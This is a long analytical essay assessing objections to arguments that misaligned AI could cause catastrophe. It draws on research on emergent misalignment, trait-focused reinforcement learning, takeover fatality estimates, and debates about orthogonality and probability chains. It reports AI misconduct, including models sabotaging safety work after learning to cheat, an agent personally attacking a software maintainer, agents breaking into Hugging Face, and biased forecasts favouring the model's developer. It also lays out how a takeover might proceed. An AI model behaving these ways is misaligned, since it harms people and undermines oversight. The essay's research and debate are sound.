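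Repairing the model afterwards may be harder than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. It then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when the questions followed a prompt about coding, it gave a substantial share of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. A developer who relied on the standard test would have thought the repair had worked.

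Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a reason why misbehavior spreads. A model can learn to misbehave in one area only, but the researchers had to add a penalty to training to achieve this. Without the penalty, a general tendency to misbehave fits the training data better than a narrow one and is more stable. This agrees with the persona account, in which a bad act is evidence about the character who commits it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies a lot between questions. A model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicts which answers will go wrong, so some of the pattern comes from what the model learned earlier.

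Emergent misalignment tests whether a model's good conduct holds up under pressure, and the results mostly support the pessimists. A few thousand narrow examples can undo much of what a model learned from people and from its developers. An optimist can fairly reply that nobody trains an assistant on sabotaged code by default. However, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect with reinforcement learning on reasoning models. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models began trying to sabotage safety work at about the point in training when they learned to cheat on badly designed tasks. Companies sometimes reward cheating by accident, so this experiment is closer to what could happen in ordinary training.

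Filtering the training data isn't a complete defense either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

### Whether good training spreads too

If teaching a model one bad habit can worsen its conduct in general, teaching it a good one might improve it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested them. In one, a manager wants to update the software of 620 working robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer suggests a safer way to do this. The researchers replaced 5 percent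 of a model's usual reinforcement learning with such conversations and rewarded answers that showed the good traits. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

The model with the trait training did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and benefit and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. A stricter version trained the model only on conversations about health and tested it on other subjects, where it improved on 17 of 19 tests. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a big improvement that still leaves a lot of cheating.

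The traits also persisted better under pressure. Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to play a bad medical adviser and measured their average scores on five health tests. The ordinary model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. They also trained models to give bad medical advice, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so perhaps any large amount of it would have made a model's habits harder to change.

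Part of the improvement came from caution. The model refused 24 percent of requests on the alignment tests, up from 13 percent, and 2.7 percent in everyday chats, up from 1.5 percent. Caution can't explain all of it, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. The model also doesn't seem to behave well only when it detects a test. It did better on 14 of the 16 tests that used data from real users, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

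This is the best experimental support so far for the optimists' fourth premise, that good conduct generalises to situations the developers didn't cover. It covers unfamiliar subjects and some deliberate pressure, but not systems far more capable than today's. It also gives little support to the words "by default". The model became better behaved because Jagadeesh and colleagues chose the traits and rewarded them. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

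### Assistants are becoming less like us

The lay objection assumes that the finished assistant still resembles the people it learned from. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. In a typical task, people decide whether strings like "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. They then checked how much probability various models assigned to the participants' responses.

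Base models predicted people better than the assistants built from them in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown. From Qwen2 to Qwen3.5, it rose from 0.02 to 0.16 for models trained to follow instructions, even as Qwen's base models got better at predicting people.

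Binz and colleagues call this a loss of "alignment", but they mean similarity to human behavior, which is different from safety. The gap was largest in language and reasoning tasks, perhaps because post-training teaches models to avoid common human mistakes. The study gives the pessimists only modest support, because avoiding errors in logic doesn't make an assistant less kind, and the familiar laboratory tasks it uses include no temptation to do harm. Its trend does fit Byrnes's prediction that more training for results will dilute what models learned from us. The dilution isn't inevitable, since further training on human responses made one model more humanlike, even on new tasks.

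### Asking the models

An easier way to find out whether a model has good values is to ask it. In late 2025, *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models from five companies how much they would want developers to give them more or less of each of 173 traits. If capable models naturally became aligned, their answers should all favor more honesty and less deception, whoever trained them. The study scored each trait for alignment and calculated how closely each model's answers matched those scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match.

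All 22 models opposed becoming more deceptive or harmful. Anthropic's models scored between 0.62 and 0.72, but xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 0.04. The author concluded that alignment comes from companies training for it, rather than from models drifting towards it. A commenter argued instead that Grok had been drifting towards friendliness until xAI trained it not to.

Neither reading deserves much weight, because developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and a wrong answer had no consequences for the model. GPT-4o gave answers against becoming more sycophantic, although OpenAI had admitted that it flattered users too much. Some models may also just favor pleasant words. Adjusting for how pleasant each word sounds shrank the scores outside the Grok family by 31 to 77 percent. The scoring is debatable too, since it counts "submissive" as aligned and "independent" as misaligned.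 The survey slightly favors the pessimists' view, but it tests only the answers models give in a familiar kind of conversation. A better test would be to try to train the models towards deception and see whether those that had answered against it were harder to change.

### From research models to frontier agents

Tice and colleagues' models have about a hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.1 and answered questions one at a time, whereas frontier agents may work alone for days. Anthropic (2026) ran frontier models from six developers through simulated jobs that summer and still found agents that misbehaved. It also describes a real case in which a volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

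Milder faults appear in ordinary chats. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, includes an example. Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Evans considers today's alignment a real success, but not nearly reliable enough for systems that will make far more important decisions.

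Experiments on small models can underestimate or overestimate the risk in larger ones. Someone who had studied emergent misalignment only in models below 100 billion parameters might have dismissed it as a curiosity. But a larger model may also understand the reasons behind good conduct better, and so learn more from documents that explain them.

Repeating the pretraining experiment at full size would be very expensive. Each of the four small models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so four models with a hundred times the parameters and twenty times the text would each need about 40 million hours. A developer could spend less by adding the documents near the end of training to a model it was already building, and keeping a copy without them for comparison. It could then put both through the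 same reinforcement learning and check their conduct along the way. The hardest version of that test would train the models on tasks that take months or years, which is the training Hubinger worries about most.

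## "It would spare us": whether a little kindness is enough

Suppose ordinary training fails, and a company builds a very powerful AI whose goals differ from ours. Some people still wouldn't worry, because the AI could have the rest of the universe and leave us the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares list this objection on *Its Favorite Things*, a page of their book's supplement: "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" People who ask this grant that the AI is misaligned but reject the short argument's last premise, that such an AI would disempower or kill humanity.

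The lay version relies on the size of the universe alone. In the expert version, the AI would probably care about people a little, and that would be enough because sparing us would take almost none of its resources.

### What sparing us would cost

A sufficiently advanced AI could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, and leave a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth. If R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, Earth blocks an area of πR² out of the 4πd² over which sunlight has spread by the time it gets here. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

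πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Human bodies need far less. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), puts the power they run on at 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Sparing people would mainly delay an AI that plans to settle other galaxies. Very fast industrial growth could boil the oceans, so the AI would have to slow down or move people into shelters first. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies would move out of reach during that time. If the reachable galaxies were lost at an even rate over ten billion years, a year's delay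 would lose the AI one ten-billionth of them.

| What the AI does for people | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Leaves a gap for sunlight | 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output |
| Preserves Earth's environment | Under a billionth of everything it could ever reach |
| Keeps people alive in shelters | Less than preserving the environment |
| Scans people's brains and runs them as software | Perhaps a trillionth |

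Let c be the share of everything the AI could have that it would give up by sparing us, and let w be the weight it puts on our survival, on the same scale. Taking everything is worth 1 to the AI, and sparing us is worth 1 − c + w, so it spares us whenever w is greater than c. If c is 4.5 ten-billionths, a weight of one billionth is enough, since it is more than twice c. A weight of one trillionth is too small, and a weight of zero would be too small however little the AI had to give up.

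### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky's essay is about an AI that gives human welfare zero weight. He compares it to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. He might spend it on an expensive cookie, but mainly because he wanted the cookie rather than because he is rich. An AI with no interest in us would lose slightly by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight and gain nothing.

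Perhaps people could trade with AI for their sunlight. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours to end up with the same food, and Sylvania needs 45. But the law applies only if both countries continue to exist. Freedonia might gain even more by taking Sylvania's land, and comparative advantage didn't stop people from sending horses to glue factories once they had cars.

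Others suggest the AI might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call that a failure and build another. One AI that wants little doesn't protect us unless the others also want little or something restrains them.

These are good answers to the lay version, and Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the claim that size protects us from an AI that doesn't care. Someone who thinks the weight an AI gives us is a billionth rather than zero can accept the whole analogy. Yudkowsky adds that Arnault would run out of money before buying three billion random things at $77 each, so he would be unlikely to buy any particular one. But humanity isn't a random thing to an AI, because people built it and wrote most of what it learned from.

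### Whether an AI would care a little

Soares argued in 2023, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that a completely indifferent AI would take the Sun's energy and also burn Earth's plants and animals for fuel, since it could do both. Christiano commented that this left out the important question. He estimated that sparing us would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, so even a tiny preference about people, for or against, would outweigh what the AI could gain by using us for something else. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay much more than that for many odd causes, including the decent treatment of fictional characters.

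In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano explained why he expects AI to have a tiny preference in our favor. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know, and he thinks they would give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind. How much kindness this produces is a separate dispute, but Christiano's argument requires only that a trace of it lasts.

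He adds that a mind with many unrelated drives has many chances to acquire a kind one. If an AI had a thousand independent drives and each had a 0.1 percent chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind drive would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. But the same reasoning applies to drives that would be bad for us. If each drive also had a 0.3 percent chance of being a wish to remake people into something else, the chance of at least one of those would be 95 percent.

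Soares thinks an AI that cared slightly would probably care about something other than the humans who exist. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become creatures that understand friendship. People who saved the environment might also remove its parasites. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might replace us with a version it liked better.

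In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

Christiano answered that ordinary people try something else when the person they want to help hates their idea of help. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of human welfare to find out that people don't want to be murdered.

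Both men conceded points. Soares accepted that an AI which spent even a trillionth of its resources on people, in precisely the right way, would give them a decent chance of an enjoyable future. The exchange also moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people alive but warp them, though he said only that the probability was at least one in a thousand. Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agreed that if that training punished kindness for long enough, the kindness would disappear.

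Soares's examples are a strong reason to doubt that an AI that cared slightly about us would give us a good life. They are weaker evidence that it would fail to keep us alive, because people survive in many of the examples, however badly the AI treats them.

### A share of the budget or a price

Even an AI that cares about the right people might not care in a way that grows with its wealth. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined valuing a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. Someone with those tastes would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches, not set aside 1 percent for apples. Likewise, a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, which the AI could use for something it likes more.

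Suppose an AI minds each human death as much as losing a thousandth of a star. Eight billion deaths would then matter as much to it as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to save us. But if the delay from sparing us meant losing a galaxy, that loss would matter to it more than ten thousand times as much as our deaths.

Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means a willingness to devote perhaps a billionth of the AI's resources to people, however large those resources become. Humans have commitments like this, and he doubts that even fairly strict utilitarians would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. In the formula, w is a fixed share for Greenblatt, but for the commenter it shrinks as the AI's prospects grow. An AI with a firm rule against killing would fit Greenblatt's version, and one that only compares final outcomes would fit the commenter's.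 Neither of them has evidence about which of these kinds of superintelligence would result from training.

### Killing people it would rather keep

The formula also assumes an AI that has already won, has no competitors and is in no hurry. Otherwise, it might kill people in spite of a slight preference for keeping them:

- Killing could help it take over. A fairly weak AI might carry out threats to make people give in, or find that it can't hold on to power while they are alive.
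- People could become rivals again. Soares points out that a humanity which has just built one superintelligence could build another.
- Rapid industry could kill people as a side effect, for instance by making the planet too hot.

The calculation of what the AI would give up to spare us counts only the side effects of industry. It leaves out conflict and rivals, where the AI risks losing everything instead of a billionth. If leaving people free added one chance in a million of defeat, the AI's expected loss would be a millionth of everything, a thousand times more than it would accept if it gave our survival a weight of one billionth. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced AI civilization could guard against us with less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, the danger is greatest while the AI is still weak, which is also when it has to take over.

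When AIs compete, avoiding even the side effects puts an AI at a disadvantage. Imagine two AIs of equal size that each double their factories every month. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, its rival becomes twice as big, and its share of their combined capacity falls from a half to a third. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from the same month's delay. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

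It is hard to guess how many people a takeover itself would kill. Greenblatt takes some comfort from human coups, which typically kill a small fraction of the population. Another commenter objected that coup leaders want people left to rule, and an AI with robots wouldn't need any. A third worried that an AI could take over quickly by provoking a nuclear war. Greenblatt expects such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

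An AI might also never get around to saving us. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never carry out goals that are extremely minor, take very few resources, and have nothing to do with their main work. An AI in the middle of a vast building program might do better, but he doesn't assume it would.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates how many of the people now alive would die if misaligned AIs took over. His answer is about half on average, with about a 25 percent chance that everyone dies.

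| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Overall toll, extinction included |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AI wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. Slight care is a large part of why the chance in the first row is low. He thinks AIs would probably (85 percent) have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that such a motive would be enough about 80 percent of the time. But he doesn't expect it to prevent many of the deaths in the other two rows.

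Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and he soon became less optimistic. In the comments he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent. He gave only about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough about us, for our own sake, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on us.

He relies more on trade. Aliens that the AI meets later might reward it for having kept us alive. The AI might also spare us because it predicts that a distant civilization it can never contact would do something it wants in return, a bargain philosophers call acausal trade. A different commenter gave at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would have even a slight reason to keep us, and only a 1 percent chance that the reason would come from values left over from training. People who say "it would leave us alone" probably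 don't have trade with aliens in mind, so Greenblatt's estimate supports the lay objection less than it first appears to.

### Survival without control

The last premise of the short argument is that the AI would disempower or kill us, and the objection that it would be slightly kind answers only the part about killing. By Greenblatt's figures, someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 20 percent would put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, but the chance that humanity loses control of its future would still be 20 percent.

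*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats human survival without control as the expected outcome. It compares a barely aligned AI with people who discover a civilization of intelligent octopuses. They probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took little effort and posed no risk, but they wouldn't let the octopuses run the world. Even this limited protection would last only if the AIs kept their slight concern for us and passed it on to every AI that came after them.

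People disagree about how bad such a future would be. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80 percent of 21 forum readers didn't count disempowerment as doom, though such a small poll of forum readers is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it a tragedy for humanity to end up in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with life. One commenter told Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspects that most people would change their minds if they thought about it longer.

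## Other common objections, with and without expert support

Some people doubt that intelligence alone would let a misaligned AI take control, which it would have to do before it could decide whether to spare us. Others think that too many things would have to go wrong, or that anything so intelligent would be wise enough to behave well. An expert counterpart must deny the same premise as the lay objection, supply a mechanism or evidence, and hold up against the standard reply. Of these three objections, the first has the counterpart that best meets these conditions, and the last has the weakest. Several other common objections have no expert counterpart.

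### "Being clever is not the same as having power"

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski illustrated this objection with animals. Stephen Hawking, he wrote, was far cleverer than a cat but would have struggled to get one into a carrier, and emus outmaneuvered the Australian military when it set out to massacre them in the 1930s. "It has no body" is a cruder version of the objection. Both versions reject the short argument's last premise, about catastrophe.

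The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* gives the usual answers. An AI with an internet connection can trade shares, rent computers and hire people, so it could pay someone to do a physical task such as catching a cat. Repeated conflict also favors the cleverer side. For example, people once fought rats with clubs and now use poison and birth control.

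Advocates often add that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees, and that one uneducated human alone in the wild would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many places.

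In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor turn this observation into a theory. They define power as the ability to change one's environment and think that safety depends on power rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. A cleverer AI would likewise need tools and access, and people who use AI would gain power too. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, takeover stories that rely on brilliant prediction and manipulation are less plausible.

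Economists add a reason why ability might turn into power slowly. When a job needs several inputs, the scarcest one limits the output, however cheap the others become. Suppose that developing a new technology takes *a* years of thinking and *b* years of physical work, such as building equipment and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the whole job takes

T = a/s + b

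If a ten-year project takes six years of thinking and four of physical work, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over four years to finish it. Institutions can also slow things down, because new products need safety trials and permits, and customers take time to trust them.

Institutional delays protect us less than physical ones, because an AI planning a coup would ignore rules such as permit requirements. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, acted without authorization. Physical delays would slow even an AI that breaks the law, and Carlsmith accepts that some science needs laboratories, workers and experiments.

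Soares disagrees about how much. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argues that good enough thinking is very likely the only real bottleneck. Living cells already contain ribosomes, which build proteins from instructions, so a mind that understood protein folding well enough could design microscopic machines and pay people online to make the first parts. In the formula, *b* would shrink along with *a*, because a better thinker needs fewer experiments. If the AI needed only a tenth of the physical work, the ten-year job would take about five months.

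Carlsmith replied that stories of sudden takeover get harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking. He also expects power to grow in steps. The first airplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years before one could cross the Atlantic. Soares thinks that a nearly finished design for such machines would let an AI do impressive things, but that its full power would come only when the design was complete. Comparisons with cats or emus can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how far thought can replace experiments in a few dangerous technologies. Biologists and engineers are better placed to judge that than either man.

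Cegłowski also argued that civilization gets its power from many minds working together and that a lone genius can't do much, which fits the economists' case. But an AI need not work alone. MIRI points out that copies of a program can pass on a new skill immediately, and that no one has to recruit or train them. A large group carried out the Hugging Face attack, so the lone genius is a poor model of AI.

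The bottleneck argument holds up against the usual reply that an AI could hire people over the internet, because hiring people doesn't make cells grow faster. It is a real expert counterpart to the lay objection, but it mostly gives reasons to expect delay. Delay helps if people use the time to notice the danger and act, but much less if they are handing over power voluntarily. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain much of its power peacefully by providing valuable goods and services. Companies already give agents servers and budgets because the agents are useful.

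### "Too many things have to go wrong"

This objection doesn't deny any particular premise, so on its own it fails the first condition. A specialist can fix this by saying how likely each premise is and why. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the risk of catastrophe by 2070, giving each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
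|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialized systems may do the same work |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | Testing may expose most of the unsafe ones |
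| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier, smaller failures may prompt a response |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | People may contain it even then |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AIs might create a good future |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He never claimed much precision. Low and high guesses for each premise gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. The first two premises look much more secure now than they did in 2021, since companies are selling capable agents and competing to build better ones. Someone who accepted both outright and kept Carlsmith's other numbers would get about 10 percent.

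The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI who wrote a rebuttal, the review gives these probabilities:

- 90 percent that people build superintelligent agents;
- 30 percent that ordinary training then fails to prevent catastrophic misalignment;
- 30 percent that more sophisticated methods fail as well;
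- 40 percent that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss;
- 80 percent that it can then kill or disempower everyone.

These multiply to 2.6 percent. The blogger thinks this makes misaligned AI more likely to kill you than a car accident, and he wants the world to do far more about the risk.

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy". He argues that people give each stage a moderate probability because extreme ones feel overconfident, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. They also overlook other possible routes to the same outcome, and they don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened.

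Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge and answered that his probabilities are conditional. He thinks better methods would probably work even if ordinary training has failed. That makes the form of the calculation correct, but Harms replies that saying "I am conditioning" doesn't mean someone has revised the numbers far enough.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, every method works, and if it is hard, each method fails 60 percent of the time. At the start, each method has a 30 percent chance of failing. But once ordinary training has failed, alignment must be hard, so the next method has a 60 percent chance of failing. Replacing the blogger's second 30 percent with 60 percent doubles his result to 5.2 percent. He may have good reasons for using 30 percent, perhaps because the later methods would work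 quite differently, but the multiplication alone doesn't justify that figure.

The same trick can make catastrophe look likely. Harms imagines someone who divides the next century into single years and gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving AI in each. These seemingly generous odds imply a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

Risk estimates also depend on whether catastrophe requires all of several things to happen or only one of them. The entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's report as an example of a conjunctive model and a later argument by Soares as an example of a disjunctive one. If there were six independent ways to lose control, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 47 percent. Conjunctive estimates can also leave out some dangers. Bentham's Bulldog separately estimates an 8 percent chance of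 catastrophe from people misusing AI, and Carlsmith treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound because an AI could seize power without all six premises being true.

Carlsmith also tested whether the number of steps was driving his answer. He rewrote the argument with three premises, and again in terms of things going well, and kept getting about 5 percent. He admits that this is a weak check, since he was used to his own numbers. The comparison with Soares is more informative because Soares used the same three premises:

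| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

The two men use the same chain, but one arrives at 5 percent and the other at 77, so the length of the chain can't explain the difference. They differ only modestly on when the technology will arrive. Most of the gap comes from how they disagree about the difficulty of alignment and what happens after it fails, which the objections about correction and good behavior by default also concern.

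The expert version is therefore not fallacious, provided that someone defends each number. It supports much lower estimates than Soares's, but not the relaxed conclusion that people usually draw from "too many things have to go wrong", because those who did the arithmetic most carefully were alarmed by the result.

### "Something that intelligent would know better"

Many people expect greater intelligence to make an agent more moral. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 people, most of them British. In some, participants read about an AI called OmegaAI, whose "intelligence" was defined as only its ability to achieve whatever goal it had. They still expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Participants also expected a sudden jump in intelligence to improve moral motivation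 more in the AI than in a man named Tom.

Some people object that a superintelligence *would* know better, which rejects the premise about misalignment. The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses advocates of sliding from this claim about what is possible to a much stronger one about what is likely. That criticism is fair, but people who make this objection are claiming that a bad superintelligence is impossible, or nearly so, and the weaker claim about possibility is enough to answer them if it is true.

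Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and see the wider situation. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They think an AI with general intelligence could also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, as people do.

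Müller and Cannon illustrate their objection with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. Advocates of the risk argument expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. A real chess program is harmless because it knows nothing beyond the board, but they ask why a program that can reason beyond the board couldn't also examine its own goal. They still think instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they acknowledge that they may have missed a sound argument that AI poses an extinction risk.

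Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could certainly consider its goal, but the only standard it has for judging that goal is the goal itself. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to, so it would nearly always keep its goal. The program also isn't missing a truth when it rejects the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games of Go won, and the killing leaves that number unchanged, the claim is false, and rejecting false claims is part of intelligence.

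This answers Müller and Cannon unless there is a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's goals, and Häggström admits that his reply partly assumes there isn't. For morality to rescue us, three disputed claims would all have to be true:

- **Moral realism**: some things are objectively right or wrong.
- **Moral cognitivism**, in his sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which.
- **Moral internalism**: any sufficiently intelligent agent that finds out will act accordingly.

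Serious philosophers defend both moral realism and internalism. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 percent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, because realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than others to reject internalism.

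He also argues that internalism wouldn't help. Strong internalists say that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation to avoid it. They accept that an ethics professor can write excellent papers and feel no pull to behave well, but they say that such a professor's moral judgements aren't sincere. They could likewise say that an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, but saying so wouldn't stop the AI.

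*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a less abstract version of the objection. It calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because intelligence and values evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This suggests that a mind will have some values, but not that those values will make it safe for people, since a tiger has values too. Reinforcement learning also lets developers choose the reward. Dung cites game-playing programs that learned to circle endlessly because this earned points. In the experiments on insecure code, the more capable OpenAI model gave misaligned answers more often.

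Even a perfectly moral AI might not be good for us. Häggström cites Bostrom's example in which the moral truth is that we should maximize pleasure. An AI that obeyed this truth would turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some ethical arguments for human extinction, though they don't advocate it. *Against Coercion* (2026) says there is a "decent chance" that AI and people will agree on moral values if moral truths are real, but adds that a genuinely moral AI would follow those truths whether or not its designers liked them.

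The philosophical counterpart is therefore respectable but weak. It is a reasoned denial of the right premise, but it holds up against the stock reply only if all three claims are true in a form strong enough to govern what an AI does. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they are should reduce their estimate of the probability of catastrophe by at most a fifth.

### Objections without a counterpart

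The objection that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and yet harmless fails the third condition. Its premise is true, but a calculator has one skill and no goals, so it is weak evidence about the systems in the short argument. Carlsmith gives a 20 percent chance that there will be no strong incentive to build planning agents, mainly because many narrow systems might together do the same work. This is a better objection, and people who cite calculators could adopt it, but they would have to explain why companies are selling general-purpose agents.

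Some people object that machines have never killed millions of people on their own initiative. This is true, but no earlier machine could have planned to. The record would look just as good the day before the first disaster, so it is little evidence about a new kind of machine unless someone explains why the new kind will resemble the old. Carlsmith takes a milder form of this objection seriously. He has a general sense that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he tried to allow for this in his estimates. That is a reason for a lower estimate, but it is not evidence of anything that would prevent a catastrophe.

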